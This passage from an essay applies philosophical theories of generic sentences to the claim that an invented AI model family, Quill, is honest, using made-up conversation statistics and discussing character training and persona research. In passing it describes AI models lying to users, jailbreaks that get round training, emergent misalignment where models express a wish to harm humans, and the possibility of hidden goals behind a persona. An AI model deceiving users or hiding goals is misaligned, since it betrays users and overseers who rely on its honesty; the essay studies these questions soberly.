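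This works well for many claims about model families. If Quill's coding version gives short answers and its companion version gives long ones, "Quill models are terse and chatty" can be true even though no single model is both. The view works less well for honesty. Suppose the developer trained the companion version to comfort lonely users, and it routinely tells them things it takes to be false, such as that their estranged children are bound to call. If normal companion models do this, there are two ways of being a normal Quill with respect to honesty. "Quill models are honest" and "Quill models are dishonest" are then both true, the first because of the coding version and the second because of the companion version.

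Nickel accepts results of this sort. He holds that if As are a subkind of Bs, then "As are F" implies "Bs are F". On his view, "mammals lay eggs" is true because platypuses are mammals and lay eggs. He says it sounds false because it wrongly suggests that laying eggs is the only normal way for mammals to produce young. As evidence, he notes that "mammals don't lay eggs" doesn't sound clearly true either, whereas "ravens aren't white" does. Sterken doubts that this explanation works in general. It does seem about right for the companion, because "Quill models aren't dishonest" would be a poor thing to say to someone about to buy one. But the rule would also make "Quill models are dishonest" true if a single version were dishonest, however little anyone used it, provided that its users count it as a kind of its own.

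For Nickel, whether a way of being a K is normal depends on the explanation of why members have the property. Most sea turtles die soon after hatching, but "sea turtles live 80 years" is true because there is an evolutionary explanation of why the survivors live so long, much like the one for why ravens live 10 to 15 years. Which explanation is relevant depends on what the speaker wants to find out. Dobermans are born with floppy ears, which breeders then cut into points. "Dobermans have floppy ears" is true in a discussion of how dogs evolved, where the cutting is irrelevant, and false in a discussion of what breeders produce.

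Sterken's main objection is that this view credits speakers with too much theory. Her example is "bread from my corner bakery is yummy", which people can say without being able to explain anything about baking. Likewise, many people who call Quill honest say so just because they have found it reliable.

### Properly formed examples and defects

The philosopher Nicholas Wolterstorff, who has written on the nature of artworks, reached a similar view. He argues that "The grizzly growls" is true even if a few grizzlies are mute, because a properly formed grizzly growls. Some kinds, such as symphonies and words, can have properly and improperly formed examples. A performance with a wrong note is still a performance of the symphony, but the mistake doesn't change what the symphony sounds like.

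A model family resembles a symphony in that somebody decides what counts as a correct example. A performance can disappoint because the orchestra plays wrong notes, or because the composer wrote a dull passage that the orchestra plays correctly. Quill's lies are mostly like the dull passage, since every instance of a version runs on the same weights and computers copy weights very accurately. If Quill is honest in only 60% of pressured conversations, a faulty copy is hardly ever the reason. So if "properly formed" means "faithfully copied", almost none of Quill's 810 dishonest conversations in 10,000 can be set aside as exceptions under Wolterstorff's account. To set aside more, one has to say that the released weights were themselves a poor realisation of something, presumably the developer's plan.

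The philosopher Michael Thompson calls sentences such as "the domestic cat has four legs" natural-historical judgements. They describe a form of life, and their truth doesn't depend on how many of its members fit the description. "Mayflies breed shortly before they die" is true, though most mayflies die too early to breed. Thompson also holds that an exception is a defect, which the logical accounts leave out. If the domestic cat has four legs, a cat with three is defective in that respect.

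This view fits some claims about Quill but not others. If "Quill is honest" is true and one instance lies, most people would say that something is wrong with that instance and expect the developer to fix it. An instance that rambles may be merely unusual, even if "Quill is terse" is true. Thompson's account captures this difference, but he is writing about living things, whose form of life supplies the standard. Three legs are a defect in a cat whether or not anyone designed it. Quill has no form of life, so the standard for it must come from somewhere else.

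### Three standards of normality

In their *Introduction* to a 2012 collection on generics, Mari, Beyssade and Del Prete contrast normality as a statistical fact with normality as a norm. The same contrast explains why "turtles live to be 100" can seem both true and false. Asher and Pelletier call it true if the standard is a turtle's natural end, and false if the standard is what happens to most turtles. On their account, which standard applies depends on the context.

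For an AI model family, "normal" can mean what users usually see, what the developer intended, or what the training process produces when nothing interferes. The third standard is needed because developers train models and don't simply build them to a plan, so the result can differ from both of the others.

If "normal" means "usual", Quill's ordinary conversations are the normal ones, and lies are unusual in them. Jailbroken conversations are too rare to count as normal. Pressured conversations are also unusual, and honesty is still more common than dishonesty in them, by 540 to 360. "Quill is honest" is therefore true. But under this standard, the claim's truth again depends on how people use Quill. If most users jailbroke it, jailbroken conversations would be normal and the claim would be false.

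If normal means what the design intends, whether the claim is true depends on what the developer set out to make. Suppose it intended Quill to be honest with everyone, including users who press it to mislead. All 810 dishonest conversations are then failures. The 360 pressured ones show that training didn't fully achieve its aim, and the 90 jailbroken ones show that the safeguards were too weak. None of them makes the claim false, because each instance would have been honest had it worked as intended. This reading makes it far too easy for the claim to count as true. If every car of a certain model gets forty miles to the gallon, the model doesn't get sixty just because its designers meant it to. The design can supply the standard for "Quill is honest" only if the models meet that standard reasonably often, and do so because of how the developer made them.

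The third standard, what training produces when nothing interferes, is closest to Nickel's treatment of ravens. He takes "ravens are black" to be about how their genes express themselves in some environments, leaving out influences such as paint. A jailbreak is a fairly good analogue of paint, since a user constructs it to get round what training put there. Pressure is a poor one, because people often press each other to shade the truth, and a disposition to tell the truth only when nobody minds is hardly honesty. So the 360 pressured lies count against Quill, as do the 360 ordinary ones, in which nothing interfered.

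| Standard of normality | 360 ordinary lies | 360 pressured lies | 90 jailbroken lies | "Quill is honest" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is usual | Rare exceptions | Less common outcome of unusual conversations | Set aside as rare | True |
| What the design intends | Defects | Defects | Defects in the safeguards | True, if the models largely realise the design |
| What training produces without interference | Count against the claim | Count against the claim | Set aside as interference | Doubtful |

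Nickel's Dobermans show a further difficulty with the training standard. Developers usually train a model first on a huge body of text and then again to make it behave as they want. Quill may well have been indifferent to the truth after the first stage and become honest in the second. For a researcher who studies what models learn from text alone, the second stage is like the breeders' scissors, and "Quill is honest" may be false. For a buyer, both stages are part of the process that made the product. A similar choice arises when someone other than the developer retrains a model, though whether such altered versions are exceptions at all depends on the case.

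### Sentences that state norms

People usually say "Boys don't cry" to tell boys how to behave, not to describe them or predict what they will do. "Quill doesn't lie" can be used in the same way, and there are several explanations of how this works.

Cohen (2001) holds that a sentence of this sort has a different logical form from an ordinary generic. It means that a rule is in effect. On this reading, "a Quill model is honest" is true if the developer has adopted honesty as a rule for Quill. When a Quill model lies, it breaks the rule, but the sentence is still true. Some linguists think that generics with "a" can only express rules or something like them. This would explain a contrast noted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. "Madrigals are popular" is fine, but "a madrigal is popular" isn't, because popularity isn't part of what makes something a madrigal. "Quill models are popular"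 and "a Quill model is popular" differ in the same way.

Nickel doesn't think two logical forms are necessary. "Bishops move diagonally" is true because the rules of chess explain how bishops move, just as biology explains the colour of ravens. On his view, the developer's rule could make "Quill is honest" true only by helping to explain why Quill models are honest, so a rule that had no effect on training wouldn't be enough.

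Leslie's 2015 explanation draws on research by Joshua Knobe, Sandeep Prasada and George Newman (2013) into concepts that have both a descriptive and an ideal sense. A professional scientist who cares only about grants and publications is a scientist in the descriptive sense but not a true scientist. A postal worker who applies the scientific method whenever she can, and cares about truth above all, may be a true scientist even though science isn't her job. Leslie proposes that a generic can state a norm if and only if people have a concept of this sort for the kind it describes. On this view, "Boys don't cry" conveys that a boy who cries isn't a real boy.

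"Assistant" is plausibly such a concept. People could call a program that secretly works against its user an assistant only in name, so "assistants are honest" can state a norm. "Quill" is less clearly one. After a bad update, someone might say "this isn't the real Quill", but she may only mean that it behaves differently from the Quill she knew. If the name has no ideal sense, then on Leslie's account "Quill doesn't lie" can't state a norm, but it seems that the sentence can.

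Samia Hesni (2021) argues that the norm is not part of the sentence's meaning. Her example is "rocks aren't breakfast", which can be used to tell somebody not to eat rocks even though "rock" has no ideal sense. She explains this with Paul Grice's theory of conversation, in which listeners work out what a speaker means by assuming that she is cooperating. Suppose a manager reads a transcript in which Quill lied to a customer, and says to her engineers, "Quill doesn't lie to customers." They all know that it just did, so the engineers conclude that she is telling them to stop it from happening again. If a salesman said the same thing to a customer who had never seen Quill, the customer would take it as a description.

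Hesni's explanation fits Quill best, because it doesn't require anything special of the name and allows one sentence to serve both purposes. Unlike Cohen's view, though, it doesn't obviously explain why "a Quill model is honest" sounds more like a rule than "Quill models are honest" when the same manager says both.

### What developers write about their own models

Developers write documents about the character they want their models to have, such as Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models and OpenAI's Model Spec. The difference between describing a trait and prescribing it matters in practice in these documents, because a reader may mistake a statement of the developer's aims for a report of results.

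Suppose Quill's developer publishes such a document. "Quill should be honest" states a rule, so a lie by Quill would break the rule but wouldn't make the sentence false. "We want Quill to be honest" describes the developer, and would be false only if the developer didn't want that. "Quill is honest" could describe the models, set a rule for them, or do both. One can usually tell which from how the developer would respond to a well-documented lie. If it would correct the document, the sentence was a description. If it would correct the model and leave the document alone, the sentence was at least partly a rule.

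The two uses become hard to separate if the developer also trains Quill on the document. "Quill is honest" may then be false when the developer writes it and true a few months later, partly because the developer wrote it. A chess rule needs only the players' agreement to be in effect, but training may fail, so the developer still has to test the models to find out whether "Quill is honest" is true. Quill's 60% under pressure would be a poor result for a description, but it could be a useful measure of how far the models fall short of the rule.

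### Whether every lie can be called abnormal

If abnormal exceptions don't count, Quill's defenders can call every lie abnormal. They can blame users for the lies told under pressure, attackers for the jailbroken ones, and glitches for the ordinary ones. The same reasoning would make a family that lied in 90% of its conversations count as honest. Asher and Pelletier openly acknowledge the freedom their account allows. They consider it a virtue that their notion of normality has some "give", and they write "We've cheated, like many others" when they choose the alternatives that make "ducks lay eggs" come out true.

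The natural reply is that the developer must fix the standard before looking at the evidence. It might announce that it will count every conversation with an unmodified model, except those in which the user tries a jailbreaking technique from a list of known ones. It then has to leave out the exempt conversations whether or not Quill lied in them. In the invented figures, this removes 90 lies and 10 honest conversations. If the developer also exempted pressured conversations, it would remove 360 lies, but it would lose its best evidence that Quill is honest, which is the 540 conversations in which Quill told the truth to somebody who didn't want it to.

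This makes the claim testable but also surprisingly strict. With jailbreaks exempt, 9,900 conversations remain, and Quill lies in 720 of them. On the normality account, a normal instance must be honest on every normal occasion, so even one lie that nothing abnormal explains refutes the claim, however small the share of conversations with lies. On a frequency view, one such lie would not refute it.

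The account can allow more exceptions without becoming empty if each is supported by independent evidence. A vet can establish that a dog lost its leg in an accident without assuming that dogs have four. Suppose engineers find that in 300 of the 360 ordinary lies, a software fault had inserted another customer's instructions, telling Quill to conceal a price. They could have found the fault in the logs without seeing Quill's answers, so those 300 lies are reasonable exceptions. The other 60 lies and the 360 lies under pressure are not, unless someone finds a comparable cause for them.

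Fixing the standard in advance still doesn't show that it is the right one. A developer could announce beforehand that only questions about arithmetic count. Nickel would answer that the purpose of the inquiry determines which influences to ignore, and a law firm whose clients will press Quill to mislead has no reason to ignore that pressure. The firm needs to know the standard along with the claim, because "Quill is honest" doesn't include it.

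### Mosquitoes and sharks

Normality accounts have the most trouble with generics that people accept about rare but dangerous properties, such as "mosquitoes carry the West Nile virus" and "sharks attack swimmers". A normal mosquito doesn't carry the virus, and a normal shark doesn't attack anyone. Similarly, if Quill revealed users' passwords to strangers in one conversation in a thousand, many people would accept "Quill leaks passwords", and would still accept it after learning that a normal Quill keeps them secret.

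Asher and Pelletier reply that such sentences generalise over circumstances as well as individuals. In the appropriate circumstances, roughly those in which a mosquito picks up the virus, a normal mosquito does carry it. The sentence then means something like "mosquitoes can carry the virus". To stop this from making almost anything true, they require that the circumstances could plausibly arise for any member of the kind and explain the result in a lawlike way. In their example, "people in Kansas stand on one leg for half an hour a day" might become true if billionaires offered everyone there a million dollars to do it. It isn't true now, because no such incentive exists.

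But jailbreaks are in place, since they could happen to any instance of Quill and they explain why it lies when they do. A jailbroken Quill is dishonest nine times in ten. So if the reply makes the mosquito sentence true, it seems to make "Quill lies" true as well, even for someone who has set jailbreaks aside as abnormal to defend "Quill is honest". Asher and Pelletier could say that the two sentences concern different circumstances. They might also limit the reply to verbs like "lie" and "attack", since they are unsure whether it extends to predicates that describe states, such as "is dishonest". In that case "Quill lies" would be true and "Quill is dishonest" false, a subtle distinction to expect a customer to draw when her assistant has just lied to her.

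## The view that the claim is about what is characteristic of the family

Leslie's own theory allows for the mosquitoes and sharks that are hard for normality accounts to explain, without seeking a single condition that covers both them and "ravens are black". In her view, generics express the mind's most basic way of generalising, which children use before they can talk and which treats different sorts of information differently. Words such as "all" and "most" make the mind generalise in some less natural way. This would explain a result that Leslie takes from Hollander, Gelman and Star (2002). Three-year-olds gave the same pattern of answers whether they were asked "are all fires hot?", "are some fires hot?" or "are fires hot?", and the pattern matched adults' answers to the plain generic. Yet three-year-olds coped well with "all" and "some" when asked about four crayons in front of them.

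### Three routes to a true generic

On this account a generic can be true in three ways. The first depends on what Leslie calls characteristic dimensions. We expect every kind of animal to have its own noise, diet and way of reproducing, so when we meet a new kind we already have slots to fill. A single duck that lays an egg can fill the reproduction slot for ducks, at least tentatively, and the share of ducks that lay eggs doesn't matter.

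For manufactured things, the slot is mostly for what the thing does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example "Orange-Crusher-2000s crush oranges", and in a later version of her theory, Leslie says an artifact's only characteristic property is its function or purpose. "Quill answers questions" qualifies easily. It is harder to say whether "Quill is honest" does. People get an assistant for its answers, and honesty makes those answers worth having, much as sharpness makes a knife worth having, but that may not be close enough to a function.

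The second route is for striking, often horrific properties that are useful to learn about early. Here too, a few members are enough if the others are disposed to have the property. A mosquito without the virus, for example, could still pick it up. But people don't conclude that accountants are murderers when one or two are convicted of murder, because they don't think accountants in general are inclined to murder.

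All other generics take the third route, which requires a majority. "Barns are red" and "cars have radios" are true only because most barns are red and most cars have radios. If honesty is neither striking nor part of Quill's function, it has to meet this requirement too. It easily does, with 9,190 honest conversations in 10,000, but Leslie's later version requires "almost all", which makes the result less clear.

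Leslie denies that these conditions give the meaning of a generic, and compares them to a theory of colour. Perhaps a thing is red if and only if standard observers in standard conditions experience it as red, but people can understand "Bob is red" without having heard of that theory. Similarly, a user can understand "Quill is honest" without knowing which route makes it true. Sterken's complaint that Nickel credits ordinary speakers with too much theory therefore does not apply to Leslie.

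Some linguists hold that a generic describes the stereotype of a kind. The usual objection, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy repeats, is that "snakes are slimy" would then be true if enough people associated snakes with slime. A developer could likewise make "Quill is honest" true by advertising. On Leslie's account, some members of the kind must have the property, whatever people believe.

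The account also limits what a listener may conclude from a generic. Asher and Pelletier think that anyone who accepts a generic may presume that the next member fits it. Leslie replies that nobody should reason "mosquitoes carry the West Nile virus, Buzzy is a mosquito, so Buzzy carries the virus". She thinks people find such inferences attractive only when they also believe that all normal members have the property. So a customer who accepts "Quill leaks passwords" needn't presume that Quill is leaking hers.

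### Exceptions that show a rival property

Whichever way a generic comes to be true, Leslie also requires its exceptions to be negative, meaning that they merely lack the property and have nothing equally vivid in its place. Drakes don't lay eggs, but they have no other way of producing young, so "ducks lay eggs" is still true. If some ducks bore live young, we would have to say "ducks lay eggs or bear live young" instead. Similarly, "peacocks have fabulous blue-green tails" is true even though the females are drab, but it wouldn't be if the females had fabulous pink tails.

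Leslie uses this condition to explain why people reject some generics that fit most members of a kind. Elementary school teachers who aren't women are men, and "elementary school teachers are female" seems to leave them out. "Ducks are female" leaves out the drakes in the same way.

Exceptions to "Quill is honest" are nearly always positive exceptions, the kind that damages a generic. A model that declines to answer or admits that it doesn't know is still honest. To be an exception it has to lie, and lying is an especially vivid alternative to honesty. "Quill is helpful" is more robust, because when Quill refuses a request it usually just fails to help. Only something like sabotage would be a positive exception.

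Applied strictly, the condition would make "Quill is honest" false after one lie, but a single white raven would also make "ravens are black" false. One could reply that an albino raven merely lacks pigment, but one could also say that a liar merely lacks candour. Leslie more plausibly says that people are far readier to keep a generic when its exceptions are negative than when they are positive. Even this looser claim needs more evidence. Leslie acknowledges that she relied on her own judgements of the sentences in her early work, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls for more experiments on exceptions.

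### Why blame may be harder to refute than praise

The condition on exceptions and the striking route together suggest an asymmetry between good and bad traits. The asymmetry comes from applying Leslie's theory to an invented family, not from an experiment, and it appears when one compares two claims about the same 10,000 conversations.

| | "Quill is honest" | "Quill deceives people" |
|---|---|---|
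| Likely route | Majority | Striking property |
| Conversations that fit | 9,190 | 810 |
| Exceptions | 810 | 9,190 |
| What the exceptions are like | Lies | Mostly uneventful conversations without a lie |

Customers would want a warning about an assistant that deceives people, so "Quill deceives people" can be true by the striking route, and 810 conversations are plenty for that. The 9,190 honest ones do little to undermine it, because most of them merely lack a lie, as when Quill converts a recipe to metric units. They are like the drake's lack of eggs. Each of the 810 lies, however, is a positive exception to "Quill is honest", so 8% of the conversations could be enough to defeat that claim.

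The striking route also requires the other instances to be disposed to deceive, and software meets this condition more easily than accountants do. If one instance lies when a customer asks about a fee, another with the same weights and instructions would probably lie in answer to the same question. A single instance is therefore unlikely to be the only one disposed to deceive. But one version can have this disposition when others lack it, so a lie by Quill's companion version may be poor evidence about its coding version.

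Some honest conversations are also vivid, which weakens the asymmetry. In 540 of the 10,000 conversations, someone pressed Quill to mislead and it told the truth anyway. If she sees Quill admit, before anyone asks, that it has just deleted a user's files, that is much more like seeing a duck bear live young than seeing a drake fail to lay. A developer answering the accusation would do better to publish a few dozen such cases than thousands of conversations in which Quill gave an honest recipe.

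The accusation may also be too narrow. Leslie requires the kind to be a good predictor of the striking property, which is why we don't say that animals carry the West Nile virus. The infected mosquitoes are animals, but most animals have no disposition to carry it. Quill's rivals, however, are disposed to lie, and on the invented figures they lie more often than Quill. Anyone who accepts "Quill deceives people" on these grounds should therefore be just as ready to accept "AI assistants deceive people".

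### Experiments on striking properties

Neufeld, Bosse and colleagues review the experiments on the striking route in *Giving Generic Language Another Thought*, and the results are mixed. Prasada and others (2013) found that between 70% and 77% of participants accepted generics such as "sharks attack bathers", the kind of sentence that inspired the route. But participants accepted these generics less often than ones about characteristic properties, and the rest did not accept sentences that Leslie counts as true. Cimpian, Brandone and Gelman (2010) found that adults accept a generic at a lower prevalence of the property when the property is dangerous.

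Tasimi and others (2017) found that a striking property made people readier to accept generics about artifacts and animals, but not about groups of people. It is unclear which of these Quill would be treated like. It is a manufactured product, but "honest" and "deceives" are words we mostly use of people, and some users talk to an assistant much as they would to a colleague. If they judge Quill as they judge appliances, a few lies might be enough for them to accept "Quill deceives people", but if they judge it as they judge people, its lies might have to be more common.

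Lazaridou-Chatzigoga and others (2019) studied how people apply a striking generic after hearing it. They introduced children and adults to invented creatures such as "glippets", which loved to play with toys or, in the striking version, with fire. Then they showed participants a new glippet and asked whether it had the same property. Both children and adults extended the striking property less readily than the neutral one. In a second experiment, participants first met one or three glippets that lacked the property. They still extended both properties to some degree, but the exceptions discouraged them more from extending the striking one.

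This seems to count against half of the asymmetry, since it suggests that honest conversations do weaken what people conclude from "Quill deceives people". However, the experimenters asked about the next glippet, not about whether the generic was still true. A customer could still say that Quill deceives people while expecting her next conversation to be honest. Playing with fire is also a fairly mild example, because the experimenters needed properties suitable for children. People may react differently to a deadly virus, or to an assistant that lies about money.

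### Caution without exaggeration

Neufeld and colleagues explain why people accept "sharks attack bathers" without assuming that these people overestimate how often sharks attack. A swimmer may know that a shark is very unlikely to attack her and still stay out of the water, because an attack would be so bad. Her caution depends on the expected harm, which is the probability of an attack multiplied by how bad it would be for her.

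Suppose a law firm correctly believes that Quill lies in 1% of its contract summaries. An uncaught lie would cost the firm £5,000, and a check that always catches lies costs £40 per summary. Relying on an unchecked summary has an expected cost of 0.01 × £5,000 = £50, so the firm should check every one, even though 99% are honest. If a lie would cost only £500, the same estimate of how often Quill lies would give an expected cost of £5, and checking would waste money.

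The same reasoning can explain the glippet finding. Listeners know that people use generics about dangerous properties even when few members have them, so they can reasonably infer a lower prevalence from "glippets love to play with fire" than from "glippets love to play with toys". Neufeld and colleagues suggest, as a possibility worth exploring, that the downsides of avoidance might also explain the limit that Tasimi and others found. Avoiding certain animals and artifacts often has downsides, but people may expect greater ones from refusing to deal with a whole group of people.

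If they are right, a customer who says "Quill deceives people" may have an accurate idea of how rarely it does so. She could still respond badly, for example by switching to one of Quill's rivals at random. On the invented figures, she would gain nothing by this, because the rivals lie more often on average.

### Whether Quill is honest because it is Quill

Frequency and danger both leave open whether Quill's honesty has anything to do with its being Quill. The psychologists Sandeep Prasada and Elaine Dillingham (2006) draw a helpful distinction between k-properties and t-properties. Khemlani, Leslie and colleagues (2007) explain in *Do Ducks Lay Eggs?* that both are common among the members of a kind, but only k-properties are ones we expect a member to have because it belongs to the kind. "It has four legs because it's a dog" is a reasonable explanation, but "it's red because it's a barn"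 hardly is. Leslie's own category of characteristic properties differs slightly, since it includes some that most members lack, such as laying eggs.

When Quill tells a customer the truth about a fee, whether "because it's Quill" is a good explanation seems to depend on whether Quill was under pressure. In ordinary conversations, Quill is barely more honest than its rivals, perhaps mainly because nobody has given any of them a reason to lie. Under pressure, Quill is honest in 540 of 900 conversations, compared with the 405 expected at its rivals' rate. Something about Quill seems to account for the additional 135.

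But comparing Quill with its rivals can't settle the question, which depends on why Quill is honest. A dog has four legs because it's a dog, even though cats have four legs too. Similarly, honesty can be a k-property of Quill if its developer trained it to be honest, even if every rival developer did the same. But if Quill is honest only because its users ask easy questions, honesty is a t-property, however often it answers honestly.

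A model family also differs from a species in how its members come to share traits. Tigers inherit their stripes from other tigers, but a developer may train a new version of Quill from scratch, so it may share little with the old one except a name and the people who made it. In that case, "Because it's Quill" can explain honesty across the whole family only if the developer does something to make each version honest.

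### Training a trait into a family

Anthropic's *Claude's Character* (2024) describes an early attempt to do this. Anthropic first used what it calls character training on Claude 3, during the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Researchers wrote a list of traits in the first person, including one about telling the truth rather than saying what people want to hear. Claude then made up user messages relevant to a trait, wrote several replies to each with the traits in view, and ranked the replies by how well they fitted the traits. Anthropic used the rankings to train a preference model, which scores replies, and used that model to teach Claude the traits. The process needed no human ratings, although researchers closely checked how each trait changed Claude's behaviour.

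Anthropic wanted its models to keep their good traits as they became larger and more capable, so it was aiming for traits that would outlast a single version. It also didn't want Claude to treat the traits as "rules from which it never deviates", and hoped only to nudge its general behaviour towards them. Even if the training worked as intended, the result would be a tendency with exceptions, which a generic describes better than a universal claim does.

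The post gives no figures for how honest Claude 3 was. The main effect it mentions is that many people found the model more engaging. Anthropic thought character training might partly explain this, but added that an engaging model doesn't necessarily have a good character. Another weakness of the method, particularly for honesty, is that a model that ranks its own replies can reward any that sound candid, including skilful lies.

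Anthropic expected its approach to change, and it left open whether models should have one coherent character or one that customers can adjust. Its later constitution for Claude describes the character it wants at much greater length than the traits it quoted in 2024 did. If a developer trains every version towards the same description and the training works, "because it's Quill" is a good explanation of why an instance told the truth. If customers can adjust the character, the explanation may have to mention the customer too.

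### When researchers write the generic

People who test models also write generics, often in paper titles. In *Why Use Generic Language in Science?*, Lemeire argues that a scientific generic presents a property as one of those that make the category useful to the discipline as a kind. What the generic implies therefore depends on the discipline's aims. Lemeire compares two research findings stated as generics. "Sound waves carry gravitational mass" is about every sound wave. "Americans overestimate social class mobility" means that Americans' average estimate is above the true level, not that any given American probably overestimates it.

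Lemeire extends the theory to everyday generics, which serve everyday purposes. "Quill models are honest" could then be a claim about an average when it is a paper's title, and a claim about what a customer can expect from her own assistant when a friend says it to her. The drawback is that nobody can tell from the sentence alone what evidence would refute it. Lemeire warns that novices may misread scientific generics for this reason, and he suspects that experts sometimes do too.

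On this theory, honesty also has to be connected in the right way with Quill's other traits. Suppose the training that makes Quill honest also makes it admit mistakes and resist flattery. A researcher who learns that a model is a Quill can then predict a good deal about it, and honesty is one of the properties that make "Quill" a useful category. But if honesty varied between versions independently of the other traits, knowing that a model is a Quill would be little help in predicting whether it is honest. "Quill models are honest" might then be a poor scientific generic even in a year when every version happened to be honest.

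Lemeire also holds that every scientific generic presupposes that its subject is a kind worth generalising about, and he thinks this can encourage researchers to generalise too far. He cites a review in which 94% of the psychology papers examined had sampled only people from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies. Many psychology papers nevertheless state their findings as facts about "people". An evaluator who tests one version of Quill, in English and with polite users, and then writes "Quill is honest" overgeneralises in a similar way. "Quill 4 was honest in 96% of polite English conversations" would be a clumsier title, but readers would not mistake it for a claim about the whole family.

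## The view that the claim describes one character or the kind itself

On the views described so far, the truth of "Quill is honest" depends on many versions, instances or conversations. The grammar suggests a simpler reading, in which "Quill" names one thing and "is honest" describes it. That thing could be the kind itself or a character that the models portray.

### One subject or many

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Greg Carlson's 1977 dissertation treated plurals such as "tigers" as names of kinds, much as "Mary" names a person. On this account, the world contains kinds as well as ordinary objects, and "Cats like Bob" has the simple form Like(cats, Bob).

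Most linguists now prefer a form with more parts:

Gen x [tiger(x)] [striped(x)]

The variable x works like a pronoun that doesn't yet refer to anything in particular. The first bracket, the restrictor, picks out what the generalisation covers, here tigers. The second, the scope, gives the property the sentence ascribes to them. Gen is the unpronounced operator that connects the two, as "usually" does in "tigers are usually striped". The frequency and normality views mostly disagree about what Gen means.

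Carlson himself adopted an operator with two brackets in 1989, because of sentences like "typhoons arise in this part of the Pacific". This can mean that typhoons in general start there, or that this part of the Pacific generally produces some typhoons. "Quill's lies occur in long conversations" is ambiguous in the same way:

Gen x [Quill's lie(x)] [in a long conversation(x)]

Gen c [long conversation with Quill(c)] [contains a lie(c)]

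If the first reading is true, a customer who keeps her conversations short has little to worry about. The second is much worse for anyone who needs a long conversation. Carlson's earlier theory had no operator with two brackets, so it could produce only the first reading.

David Liebesman (2011) rejects the Gen operator. He holds that "tigers have stripes" ascribes stripes directly to the kind, just as "dodos are extinct" ascribes extinction to the kind. Cohen (2012) takes an intermediate position, arguing that every generic starts out as a claim about a kind, but that listeners often have practical reasons to reinterpret it with Gen.

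Liebesman's reading is more tempting for "Quill" or "Claude" than for "tigers". A family name is singular and looks like a person's name, and users say "Quill told me" as they would say "Mary told me". They can also say "Quill is widespread and honest", and since only a kind can be widespread, it is natural to think the kind is honest too. But "Volvo is reliable" also has a singular subject, and people would stop believing it if the cars kept breaking down.

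### Cats that lick themselves

"Cats lick themselves" normally means that each cat licks its own body. If the sentence were directly about the kind, its form would be Lick(cats, cats), which would also fit cats that licked only each other. "Quill models correct themselves" raises the same problem, since an instance correcting its own mistakes is quite different from a new version correcting an old one's. Leslie adds sentences such as "lions that see a gazelle chase it", where "it" stands for a different gazelle with each lion, so the sentence seems to describe the lions one at a time.

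A defender of the direct view can reply that "lick themselves" expresses the single property of licking oneself, which the sentence ascribes to the kind. Similarly, the lions can have the property of chasing any gazelle one sees. But the defender must add that a kind can have a property derivatively, through its members, because a kind that literally had the property of licking itself would again be a case of Lick(cats, cats). A lawn, for example, is green because its blades of grass are green, yet "the lawn is green" doesn't seem to contain a hidden generalisation about blades. Carlson's early theory used an operator, written G′, to turn a property of members into a property of the kind. The kind had this new property if its members had the original one regularly enough.

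This view may preserve the grammatical analysis, but it doesn't explain what makes a kind honest. A kind never asserts anything, so if Quill the kind is honest, that must be because of something about the models or how the developer made them. Carlson thought that a semantic theory needn't specify how much regularity is enough, just as it needn't specify how to find out whether John is red. That is a reasonable limit on semantics, but it doesn't help a buyer who knows that Quill is honest in 91.9% of its conversations and wants to know whether the kind is honest. She still has to ask whether the rate is high enough, whether the lies are abnormal, or whether honesty is characteristic of Quill. The disputes about Gen therefore arise again as disputes about how kinds get their properties.

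### A character that the models play

The subject of "Quill is honest" may be a character, which can lie as a kind cannot. In William Goldman's novel *The Princess Bride*, several men in succession play the Dread Pirate Roberts. "Roberts is merciless" can describe the pirate they all play rather than generalise about the men. Keeling and Street (2026) use this example in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* to argue that a character can survive a change of performer. If "Quill" works like "Roberts", then "Quill is honest" describes one character, and the versions and instances are its performers.

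Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, which Anthropic published, explain how a language model could come to play such a character:

1. In pre-training, the model learns to predict how texts continue. Suppose that in a story Linda asks David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants. To continue it well, the model has to represent what each of them wants. In this way it learns to simulate a great many personas, including real people, fictional characters and AI systems.
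2. The developer gives the model a dialogue between a user and an "Assistant", and has it write the Assistant's part.
3. In post-training, the developer adjusts the weights so that the Assistant's replies are more like the ones it wants. This refines the model's picture of the Assistant, because each rewarded reply is evidence about what sort of character would give it.
4. Users therefore deal mainly with this character, and its traits largely explain how the system behaves.

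Some of the evidence comes from surprising effects of the third step. Betley and colleagues (2025) found that a model trained to write insecure code for simple tasks also began to express a desire to harm humans. This didn't happen when the training prompts explicitly asked for insecure code. The code was much the same, but writing it seems malicious only when nobody asked for it. Berglund and colleagues (2023) trained a model on many versions of the statement that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model used German, although it hadn't been trained on examples of German replies. So training Quill on the sentence "Quill is honest" might help to make it true.

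Marks and colleagues also draw a practical lesson about honesty. If a developer wants a model to keep its instructions secret and rewards the model for denying that it has any, the theory predicts a character that is more willing to lie in general. Rewarding the model for saying that it can't discuss its instructions would be safer.

Other evidence comes from how models describe themselves. A Claude model running a vending business told a customer that it was wearing a navy blue blazer. Developers have no obvious reason to train a model to say this, but it makes sense if the model bases the Assistant partly on human characters. Wang and colleagues (2025) looked inside GPT-4o and identified a pattern of activity that controls much of the misbehaviour that follows harmful training. The same pattern responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text.

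The experiments with code are the most persuasive, since few people would have predicted their results without a theory like this. But they show only that a model's traits tend to change together, not that a character is responsible for everything the model does. Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is. The possibilities range from the model being a neutral simulator, where only the character has goals, to the model having alien goals of its own, which the character hides.

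One experiment by Marks and colleagues counts against the purely neutral picture. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue a user's message in which a coin toss would decide between a problem about dice and a plan to poison a city's water. The model made the coin land on the side that led to the dice problem 88% of the time, and on the other side 1% of the time. Before post-training, the model typically gave the two sides about equal chances across many versions of the test. The Assistant's preferences therefore seem to affect text that the Assistant isn't supposed to be writing. Marks and colleagues also think much heavier post-training could make the account less useful, although they did not notice this happening during 2025.

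The account also concerns one model at a time, so it doesn't guarantee that two versions of Quill play the same character. If they don't, "Quill" is more like a stage name that unrelated performers have used than like "Roberts".

### Role-play and conversation threads

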